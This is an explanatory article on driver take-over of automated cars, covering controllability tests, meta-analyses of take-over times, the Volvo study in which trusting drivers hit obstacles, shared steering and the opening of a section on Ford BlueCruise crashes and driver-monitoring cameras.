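Complacency, which took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman's experiments, is harder to reproduce. Drivers in the steer-by-wire study steered by hand throughout and had driven only about 12 kilometres before the lap with the first fault, whereas an owner may have relied on a Level 2 system for a year.

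BMW researchers tested drivers in conditions closer to ordinary driving, on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. For *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues modified a car so that a safety driver in the passenger seat could make it drift towards the hard shoulder. The safety driver also had pedals and extra mirrors. Twenty people took part, 12 of whom had never used partial automation. The first drift came with an urgent warning, but the second did not. Everyone steered back, and all those whose reactions could be timed from video responded in less than 1.5 seconds.

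The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive, traffic was light and the shoulder was clear. This was a responsible precaution, but it means the result applies only to attentive drivers. In later interviews, 8 of 18 participants said that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving. They had still reacted quickly, but people with that belief might look away on a longer trip.

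Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the controllability classes are based on the assumption that the driver is attentive. Testing more drivers cannot solve this problem, because even 299 passes by attentive drivers would not show how many owners are attentive when a fault occurs.

The BMW study also shows that results depend heavily on the definition of a pass. Several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car after a driver reacted very strongly. Witt and colleagues counted every drift as controllable because nobody lost control or came close to crashing. Under the cone rule, the drivers who crossed the marking would have failed.

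### Simulator, track or road

A simulator lets researchers repeat exactly the same emergency, at any speed, without hurting anyone. But participants know they cannot be hurt, so they may brake later or take more chances than they would in a car. They may also feel less of the movement that would alert them to a problem in a real car. Yet people who come to a laboratory to drive a simulator may expect an emergency, so tests could either underestimate or overestimate how well drivers would keep control on the road.

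Late reactions in a simulator matter less when researchers are comparing designs. If every driver reacts half a second late, the better of two warnings may still perform better. But a controllability class depends on the actual share of drivers who cope, and half a second could change that share greatly.

Test tracks allow researchers to use real cars and expose drivers to real forces, but safety limits what they can test. fka kept speeds to 80 km/h and warns against extending its results to higher speeds, where cars respond differently to steering. It suggests using a moving-base simulator for those speeds. Public roads are more realistic, but researchers can hardly trigger a dangerous fault there while the driver is reading a message. Westerhuis and colleagues describe the choice of setting as a trade-off between experimental control and realism. No single setting offers enough of both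 to settle a controllability rating.

### Experts, repetition and field data

The RESPONSE code covers systems up to Level 2. Its successor for Levels 3 and 4 came from L3Pilot, a research project that ran from 2017 to 2021 with support from EUCAR, the European carmakers' research council. Cao and colleagues set out 155 main yes-or-no questions for developers, though "no" is sometimes an acceptable answer. Nine of the questions concern controllability. Developers should consider older or unwell drivers, have experts assess a prototype during design, choose a suitable place for the final test, and check for misuse and loss of skill after the car goes on sale. The nine questions do not specify a number of drivers or a pass rate.

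They also let a company sign off controllability based on customer clinics, expert assessments or both. An expert watching a recording can tell a smooth recovery from a wild swerve that happened to miss every cone, while both would pass a pass-or-fail test. Experts can also try faults that would be too dangerous for novices. *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015) describes a method for motorcycles, which the researchers tried on three hazardous events to check whether ratings were consistent between riders.

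The steer-by-wire study is a rare check on such judgements. Results from ordinary drivers matched the experts' judgements in 9 of the 11 combinations with enough data. This is encouraging for brief steering faults at moderate speed, but it provides little evidence about whether experts can predict the behaviour of someone who has stopped watching the road.

Exposing each driver to several faults is an easy way to collect more data, but a driver who has met one fault is ready for the next, and 20 drivers who each meet two faults are still a sample of 20. fka advises against more than two faults per person. Repeated exposure is more useful for studying how drivers change as they get used to a system, which Cao and colleagues ask developers to consider. Such a study would take weeks of normal use instead of an afternoon on a track.

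Combining studies works well if the studies match. Fifteen groups of 20 drivers who all coped with the same fault in the same car would be enough to show that at least 99% of drivers can cope with it. Real studies differ in the car, the fault and the definition of a pass. Pooling all 279 events from the steer-by-wire study, including two failures, gives a lower bound of just under 98%, and even that requires treating a dozen different combinations as one and counting most drivers twice.

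Unlike the other methods, field data can show how people behave when no researcher is present. Cao and colleagues recommend that cars send anonymous statistics on misuse to the manufacturer, but note that privacy rules and missing sensors may limit what it can collect. Such records could show how often drivers look away, but they will contain few examples of any particular dangerous fault, because engineers work hard to make those rare. Engineers also choose the controllability class in the concept phase, before the car exists, so any field data they use must come from an earlier model.

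## How long drivers take to resume control

The drivers in the fka and BMW tests were watching the road when the fault occurred, but drivers using Level 3 automation do not have to watch it. Researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied how early a car must ask its driver to take back control. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. They told the participants that the system was flawless and that they didn't have to watch the road unless it asked them to. Participants did a visual search task for 30 seconds at a time, on a tablet or a centre-console screen, with a running score to keep them absorbed.

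After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up behind the steering wheel. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in the participant's lane. Half the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had left empty. A separate group drove the same road manually, without a warning tone.

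Because people often nudge a steering wheel unintentionally when they grab it, Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate only if the driver turned the wheel at least 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal at least 10% of its travel. They used cameras and an eye tracker to record earlier steps, such as when drivers first looked at the road and when their hands reached the wheel. Many later studies adopted the same thresholds for steering and braking.

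When participants had 5 seconds to take over, they first braked deliberately after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered deliberately after 2.27 seconds. When they had 7 seconds, the averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. They used roughly half of the two extra seconds to decide and the other half for the manoeuvre.

Drivers with less time to take over reacted faster but generally worse. They relied more on the brakes, and three of them made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so even a successful take-over could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot.

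The groups were small, with 15 people in one and 13 in the other after exclusions, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Peak acceleration, a rough measure of how violent the manoeuvre was, averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with 5 seconds and 5.7 with 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for a difference from manual driving is stronger. People who were already driving reached only 2.9 and 1.8 in the same two situations, so even participants with 7 seconds handled the car more roughly than manual drivers with 5.

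### What 129 experiments found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They included experiments in which people used Level 2 or higher automation with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, then had to brake, steer or press a button in response to a request or an event on the road. They excluded experiments in which the obstacle came into view at a different moment from the request, because it was unclear which one the driver was responding to.

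These experiments produced 520 average take-over times, one for each group of people and set of conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In one experiment, people who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the influences. Their standard case is an urgent take-over at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver who is looking at something but not holding it. Each row below changes one of these conditions.

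| Condition | Estimated average (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 2.15 |
| Level 2 | 1.62 |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |

The model uses the logarithm of take-over time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by 1.20. A driver doing both would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

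Occupying a driver's hands appears to delay take-over more than occupying their eyes. When researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to take-over time, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29 seconds. One explanation, from McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues' review of 83 studies, *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, is that a driver holding a tablet has to find somewhere to put it, look there and move it before reaching for the wheel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars should not let drivers use handheld devices if an urgent take-over is possible.

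A poor alert delays drivers considerably, but making an adequate alert more elaborate saves little time. Drivers resumed control about 1.4 seconds sooner when they could hear or feel the take-over request than when they could only see it, although few experiments made that comparison. Combining several kinds of signal saved about 0.2 seconds over a single kind in one experiment that McDonald and colleagues describe, and signals that point towards the hazard did not shorten take-over time on average. One visual display made drivers slower because it covered their view of the road.

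Practice helps a great deal. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment, and McDonald and colleagues add that they also crashed less. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the times come from drivers who had recently practiced. The pooled average may therefore understate how long owners who rarely have to take over would need, since they are closer to participants on the first trial.

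Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly when a younger driver would wait. In the studies McDonald and colleagues reviewed, one group of drivers over 60 had fewer collisions than younger drivers and another had more.

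### Drivers use the time they have

All the reviews agree that drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. McDonald and colleagues plotted average take-over times against time budgets of 3 to 30 seconds and found that each extra second available added about 0.27 seconds to the response, leaving the other 0.73 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers facing an emergency in an ordinary car take a similar 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to respond for each extra second available.

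Zhang and colleagues explain this as a difference between what drivers can do and what they feel they need to do. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and shifts in the seat before taking the wheel. Drivers may therefore take over slowly because they are being careful, or quickly only because the situation is urgent.

A more recent meta-analysis, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, supports that reading. It covered 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes, according to a summary by NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Haste probably does not cause all of this, since a sudden obstacle forces drivers to respond quickly and also makes a crash more likely.

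The two meta-analyses disagree on other points. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that an extra second of time budget lengthens the response by only 1.8%, or about 0.05 seconds on a typical take-over. They also find that response times are longer with urgent requests and shorter in heavy traffic, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues report. The traffic findings may be compatible, because a later analysis by Gold's group, which McDonald and colleagues cite, found the slowest responses at a middling density of about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers can see at once that the next lane is free on an empty road or occupied in a dense queue, but at densities in between they have to look and judge.

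### Take-overs without an emergency

Most everyday take-overs should be routine, such as when a car nears its owner's motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control with no obstacle ahead and no deadline, sometimes while reading a newspaper and sometimes while monitoring the system. The drivers took considerably longer than those in the emergency experiments, and reading made their take-over times longer and more varied. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, reported a median difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds between unhurried and hurried take-overs, depending on how absorbed the driver was in another task.

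*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared unhurried takeovers on two English motorways with those in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on, and 26 others drove the simulator. From time to time, a synthetic voice asked them to resume control when they felt it was safe. The median response time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the slowest responses took 15.41 and 25.75 seconds, respectively.

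Drivers in the simulator took about a second and a half longer to resume control than drivers on the road, but the simulator itself may not be the cause. The drivers on the road had received extra training for insurance reasons and could take over by braking or steering, whereas those in the simulator had to press a button on a touch screen. The requests also came less than a minute apart, so drivers had no time to forget about them.

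Carmakers' own records show faster responses. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds across 272 take-overs on public roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a newspaper would respond.

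A takeover request can also come too late for any driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars warned the driver an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. All 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected were longer. Drivers of these two cars therefore have to notice the problem before the warning, as the Level 2 rules already require.

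### Why the average misleads

A 5-second budget can be too short for some drivers even when the average response time is 2.72 seconds. Most drivers who respond near the average will cope, and crashes mainly involve those who respond much later. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to consider the range of times as well as the average.

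Take-over times spread further on the slow side than on the fast side, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but there is no similar limit on how long a driver can take. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this shape.

As an illustration, suppose that take-over times are log-normal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. These are round numbers and do not describe any particular car. The bell curve of the logarithms then has a spread *s* and a centre *m*, where

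*s*² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, so *s* = 0.472

*m* = ln 3 − *s*²/2 = 0.987.

The share of drivers who have not responded after *t* seconds is the area under a standard bell curve to the right of (ln *t* − *m*)/*s*. For 7 seconds, that point is (1.946 − 0.987)/0.472 = 2.03, so about 2% of drivers have not yet responded. The first row of the table gives the same calculation for three time budgets.

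| Share of drivers (illustration) | 5-second budget | 7-second budget | 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response by the end | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| No response by the end, if all times are 26% longer | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Response too late to stop from 120 km/h | 43% | 10% | 1% |

With the log-normal curve, about 2,700 drivers in a million would still not have resumed control after 10 seconds, the time that UN rules use for Level 3 cars. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give fewer than two in a million, so assuming one can badly understate the number of slow drivers.

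The second row shows the effect of every driver taking 26% longer to resume control, the increase Zhang and colleagues estimate for a handheld device. The average rises by less than a second, but the share of drivers who miss a 7-second deadline triples. Real take-over times do seem to stretch in this way, with more variation between drivers in conditions where the average is longer. Across 397 of the averages, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

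The third row accounts for braking, because a driver's first input does not by itself avoid a crash. Braking hard from 120 km/h uses up 2.1 seconds of the budget, as worked out earlier, so a driver with 7 seconds has to respond within 4.9 seconds to stop short of the obstacle. One driver in ten would respond too late, which is the most that a C2 rating permits, though some of these drivers could still steer around the obstacle. The 43% for a 5-second budget is surely too high for real drivers, because the calculation assumes that people respond no faster when they have less time, and the participants in Gold's experiment clearly did respond faster.

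Published averages also leave out the worst cases. Some participants never respond, so they have no take-over time to include, and the average looks better than it should. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from responses slower than the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who is asleep, and they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. An experiment with 20 or 30 people is too small to measure that percentile.

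### After the hands are back on the wheel

Drivers may still not drive well after they take over. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers during the minute after the automation switched off. They drove in a simulator at the University of Leeds, travelling at 70 mph on a motorway with gentle curves. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered by hand for a minute before the automation resumed.

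For about the first 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections in either drive. Then the corrections rose sharply and the car wandered more in its lane, and both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, the car covers about 1.2 kilometres in that time. Drivers' gaze stayed fairly steady after regular, predictable switch-offs, but when the automation switched off because they had been looking away, their gaze kept shifting for up to 40 seconds.

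These figures are compatible with an average take-over time of under 3 seconds because they measure something else. Merat and colleagues put no obstacle in front of the car during these minutes, so a driver whose car was already in the middle of its lane had little reason to steer at first. But the experiment does suggest that a driver who has just resumed control is poorly prepared for a second surprise, such as a lorry pulling out half a minute later.

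Researchers have no agreed way of scoring how well a driver takes over. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in the literature, some of which conflict. Many studies count a takeover as successful if the car never comes close to hitting an obstacle, but a driver can achieve that by braking violently, which is unpleasant for the people in the car and dangerous if somebody is close behind.

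McDonald and colleagues still concluded from this mixture of studies that shorter time budgets lead to more crashes, harder braking and less stable steering. Drivers busy with another task tend to brake rather than steer, and they control the car less well afterwards, especially if they were holding a device. Braking may be a sensible way to gain time to think, but the studies cannot yet show how much of the harm comes from responding late and how much from choosing a poor response.

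### Sleepy, sleeping and drunk drivers

Studies have repeatedly found that people tire more when the car drives than when they drive themselves, according to McDonald and colleagues. The effect on take-overs is hard to detect, and several experiments found no significant difference in take-over time between tired and alert drivers. In one, drivers were slower to look up after 20 minutes of automated driving than after 5, but no slower to take over.

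Tiredness may affect what drivers do when they resume control more than how quickly they respond. In one study, drowsy drivers and drivers fatigued by monotony both tended to brake when they could have steered. In another, drivers who felt drowsy responded as quickly as the others but swerved harder. A loud tone may get a tired driver to put a foot on the brake before understanding the scene.

Far fewer experiments have tested people with their eyes shut. In the few that Zhang and colleagues pooled, participants who had closed their eyes took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert participants with no other task. That delay is shorter than the one for using a handheld device, but people who shut their eyes on request are not necessarily asleep. One study in McDonald's review included a nap among its tasks. When participants had little time to take over, those who had been napping, typing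 or watching a film came closer to a collision than those who had been reading or watching the road. These studies do not show how long a driver in deep sleep would need.

Several studies have found that a game or a film keeps people from becoming tired, which complicates the case against letting drivers amuse themselves. On a long, empty motorway, a task on a fixed screen that delays the driver's takeover by 0.3 seconds might prevent a nap that would delay it much more.

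Alcohol has clearer effects, though the evidence comes mainly from one study. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood took over later and then controlled the car less well, especially when they had to change lanes.

### How large a budget to give

The most common time budget in take-over experiments is 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly, and another that found this may not be enough for most drivers in real take-overs. A third study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Researchers have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the disagreement comes from different aims, since drivers may still feel rushed when they have enough time to avoid a crash. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

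Liang and colleagues propose that a car should calculate the time budget for each take-over by predicting the driver's take-over time in that situation and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. Among the recommendations they reviewed, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the implied buffer was 6 seconds, so most of the budget comes after the driver's first input. In one experiment, 4 seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

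The time budget depends on which driver the car plans for. In the illustration above, the average driver needs 3 seconds plus a 4-second buffer, which gives the familiar 7-second budget. Giving 99% of drivers the same buffer requires 12 seconds. If a car could tell that its driver was alert and empty-handed, it could safely request a takeover later, and it could do so much earlier if the driver was holding a tablet. This would also avoid a drawback of long budgets, which is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. But the car's prediction of how long a driver needs has to be accurate for slow drivers in particular, and the experiments have the least data on them.

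The car also has to identify the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, it travels 400 metres in 12 seconds. A car with a map can easily give 12 seconds' notice of a motorway exit, but if its sensors first detect a crashed vehicle 200 metres ahead, the driver has at most 6 seconds.

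## The test-track study in which watchful drivers still crashed

In most take-over experiments, drivers get a signal when they need to act, but a Level 2 driver may get none. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested what drivers do without one. After half an hour of smooth automated driving on a test track, the car headed for an object in its lane without braking, steering or giving a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

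### Three experiments on one track

The researchers worked at Volvo Cars, and all 106 participants across the three experiments were Volvo employees who neither developed automation nor worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg, with a safety driver in the back. The car followed another XC90, steered by a robot, at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and the automation kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the lead car almost perfectly.

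After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a stationary object, either a full rubbish bag or a car-shaped balloon. Participants could have glimpsed the object from a crest about 11 seconds before they reached it, but the car in front then hid it again. When that car swerved, they were about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres, so a driver who wanted to stop had 1.9 seconds to respond.

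The first experiment was a baseline. The researchers told 30 people that they would ride in a self-driving car designed to manage the whole trip, but asked them to supervise it and take over if they felt the need. They got no reminders to watch the road. More than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over 8 seconds at a stretch. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the balloon car appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself 2 seconds before it would have hit the balloon car, and only one person had started to steer by then.

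People who hear that a car drives itself may well stop watching it, so the researchers gave clearer instructions in the next two experiments and removed the automatic braking. In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual stating that they were responsible for safety and had to supervise continuously, as in normal driving. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder on the instrument display if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. After longer lapses, the reminder icon turned red and the car slowed gently.

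For the third experiment, 60 people had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days before the drive. Trainers told them explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. All 60 got attention reminders. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a message if they let go for 5 seconds and a sound after 10 seconds.

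| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance. Drivers hit the balloon car almost as often as the rubbish bag (27% vs. 28% of cases), so indifference to hitting a bag probably doesn't explain the crashes.

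### Seeing without acting

In interviews afterwards, most of the drivers who had crashed said that they trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one of them said. Some could not explain their trust, while others said the car had kept its lane and distance steadily. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

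Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers to time each step of their responses. They compared 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the object with 26 who reported low trust. The two groups showed surprise at almost the same moment, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before they reached the object. But the high-trust drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. This 0.8-second difference, or 16 metres at that speed, therefore arose after the drivers had noticed something unusual. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. A third of them never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

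Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's view. A person driving by hand brakes or steers when it grows rapidly. A person who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to grow for a while first, so the same sight does not alarm them. The driver waits for the car to respond and realizes too late that it will not. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, drivers using adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for a vehicle ahead, reacted later when it failed without warning than drivers using ordinary cruise control did.

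Expectation does not fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. The researchers also asked about trust only after the event, and a driver who has just hit something may cite trust as an excuse. Victor and colleagues mention another possibility, inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something without registering it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the car in front swerved, although the videos show they were looking down the road towards it when it first came into view. Inattentional blindness could explain a late reaction, but it is a less convincing explanation for why some of them still did nothing in the last 3 seconds, when the object was in plain sight.

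*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of pedestrians and other hazards, also found that drivers could look at a hazard and still be slow to act. Drivers using hands-off automation made their first manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. The study found only one difference in when the two groups first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspected was due to chance. The UK government's review of evidence on Level 2, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, also links misplaced trust to reduced attention and slower responses.

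How often this would happen on an ordinary road is much less certain. With 76 drivers, the 28% crash rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%. Even the low end is almost twice the failure rate that a C2 rating allows, but the drivers were Volvo employees on an empty track, and they may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. They knew they were in an experiment, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. A real stationary car would probably prompt more people to act. On the other hand, these drivers had only half an hour to build up trust, far less than most owners. The automation was also unusually reliable, and all the crashes came from one kind of event, so the rate does not apply to a car that wanders in its lane and needs frequent correction.

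### What eye and hand checks miss

Regulators and carmakers mostly try to keep Level 2 drivers engaged by monitoring behavior that sensors can detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates these safeguards. Its *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* starts from the principle that drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it.

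The reminders in the Volvo experiments largely achieved this. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders spent 93% of the time looking at the road, compared with 76% for those without. Reminders are useful because a driver who is asleep or reading will miss almost any hazard. But the drivers who crashed would have passed an eye check at the critical moment, and seven of the nine who crashed under the hands-on rule would also have passed a hand check.

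Camera data from the whole trip may reveal more than data from the last few seconds. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the full half-hour for 54 of the drivers. Crashing was associated with looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and responding slowly to attention reminders. An algorithm that combined all three was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Tivesten and colleagues suggest that a car with an eye tracker could run it continuously and reduce or switch off the assistance for drivers who seem disengaged. The algorithm would first have to work on drivers other than those it was developed on, and in traffic, where people have more reasons to look around.

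The hands-on rule had no measurable effect on how drivers responded to the object. Drivers under the rule started to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching it, and those without the rule 1.6 seconds before, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, cite several studies in which drivers steered sooner and made smaller corrections if they were already holding the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another in which drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning if it had required them to hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders.

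These results are compatible if the benefit of keeping hands on the wheel depends on the type of failure. When the steering goes wrong, the wheel moves under the driver's hands, and the driver may counter-steer by reflex. In the Volvo experiments, the wheel kept moving as it had for the past half-hour. A hands-on rule may therefore protect well against steering faults but poorly against undetected obstacles, though it may also keep drivers off their phones.

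### After a failure or a warning

In the second experiment, the automation made a mistake that might be expected to reduce drivers' trust in it. After 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the lane to its left. Six of the 16 drivers never corrected the drift, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Every driver in the BMW study corrected a similar drift, perhaps because they were on a real motorway.

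Fifteen minutes after the drift, 5 of the 16 drivers hit the rubbish bag. In the most similar group of the third experiment, which had more training but no drift, 4 of 15 did. Experiencing the drift therefore had no visible benefit, though the groups are too small to rule one out. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes. Drivers may even have learned the wrong lesson from the drift, since those who did nothing saw the car correct itself.

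A take-over request had a much clearer effect. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes later experiments in which a hidden human driver played the part of the automation. When drivers on the test track got a request before they met the same kind of obstacle, none crashed. Simulator studies had found that drivers responded later and avoided hazards less smoothly after automated driving, and *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) examined these effects on a test track. Pipkorn could not confirm that the effects are severe in real cars if the request comes early enough. However, drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers for up to 15 seconds after a request, so a request that comes only a few seconds before the hazard may be less effective.

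A takeover request removes any doubt about who should act, which the drivers in the Volvo experiments misjudged. But a car can issue one only if it detects that it is about to need help. A Level 2 system that fails to detect a rubbish bag will not issue a request to avoid it.

### Sharing the steering

Victor and colleagues see two solutions. Carmakers can build automation that does not rely on the driver, or assistance that makes clear to the driver who is in charge. Shared steering is an attempt at the second. The driver and the system turn the wheel together, so the driver keeps making small corrections instead of waiting for a failure.

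*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the Delft simulator study, compared shared steering with a traded design, in which the automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel and resumes about a second after the driver stops. Participants overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road, and in every automated drive the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared steering, people reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger safety margin. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurements, because the researchers identified the first response by opposing forces on the wheel in the shared design and by a transfer of control in the traded one. They had also warned participants that the automation could cause collisions, and it failed on every automated drive, so participants had little chance to develop the misplaced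 confidence seen in the Volvo experiments. Participants felt more in control on drives in which they had reacted later, which suggests that a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to safety.

For the IIHS, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of Level 2 cars. Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, a design the researchers call cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' switched off. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison is not simply between hands-free and hands-on systems. The owners watched videos from the driver's seat and said what they would do.

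On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say so, and 48% less likely if the trailer had been weaving. In absolute terms, the difference with the weaving trailer was only about five percentage points, with about 5% of owners of cooperative systems saying they would keep their hands off the wheel, against 10% of the others. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller offers a simple explanation: "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

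People may act differently on the road from how they answer questions about a video. Owners also chose their cars, so the difference may come from who bought each car as much as from how its steering system works. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often people drove hands-free, but could not adjust for everything. Most owners in all four groups also believed that their own system stayed on while they steered, so if the design influences them, they are unaware of it.

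The survey also bears on a dispute about how good a Level 2 system should be. Some researchers argue that smooth, reliable assistance leads drivers to expect too much of it, as in the Volvo experiments. Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP, which test cars for the public, favour reliability because it makes the car's behaviour predictable. Mueller and colleagues think that shared steering could satisfy both sides if the assistance stayed on only when drivers regularly took part in the steering. Many drivers may dislike that, since fewer than a fifth of the owners in each group said they preferred to be involved in the steering. There is also little steering for them to do on a long, straight motorway.

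## The Ford BlueCruise crashes and what driver monitoring missed

In early 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on American motorways in separate crashes that killed three people in total. Both were using the mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact. A camera monitored each driver's face, and the system rated the driver attentive for the last five seconds before each crash.

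### How the camera judges a driver

Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Their driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. Software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, instruments, central screen or footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when that zone is the windscreen.

According to the NTSB, the car is designed to warn drivers once they have looked away continuously for 5 seconds. The first warning is a message on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at it. If the driver does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to walking pace or a full stop.

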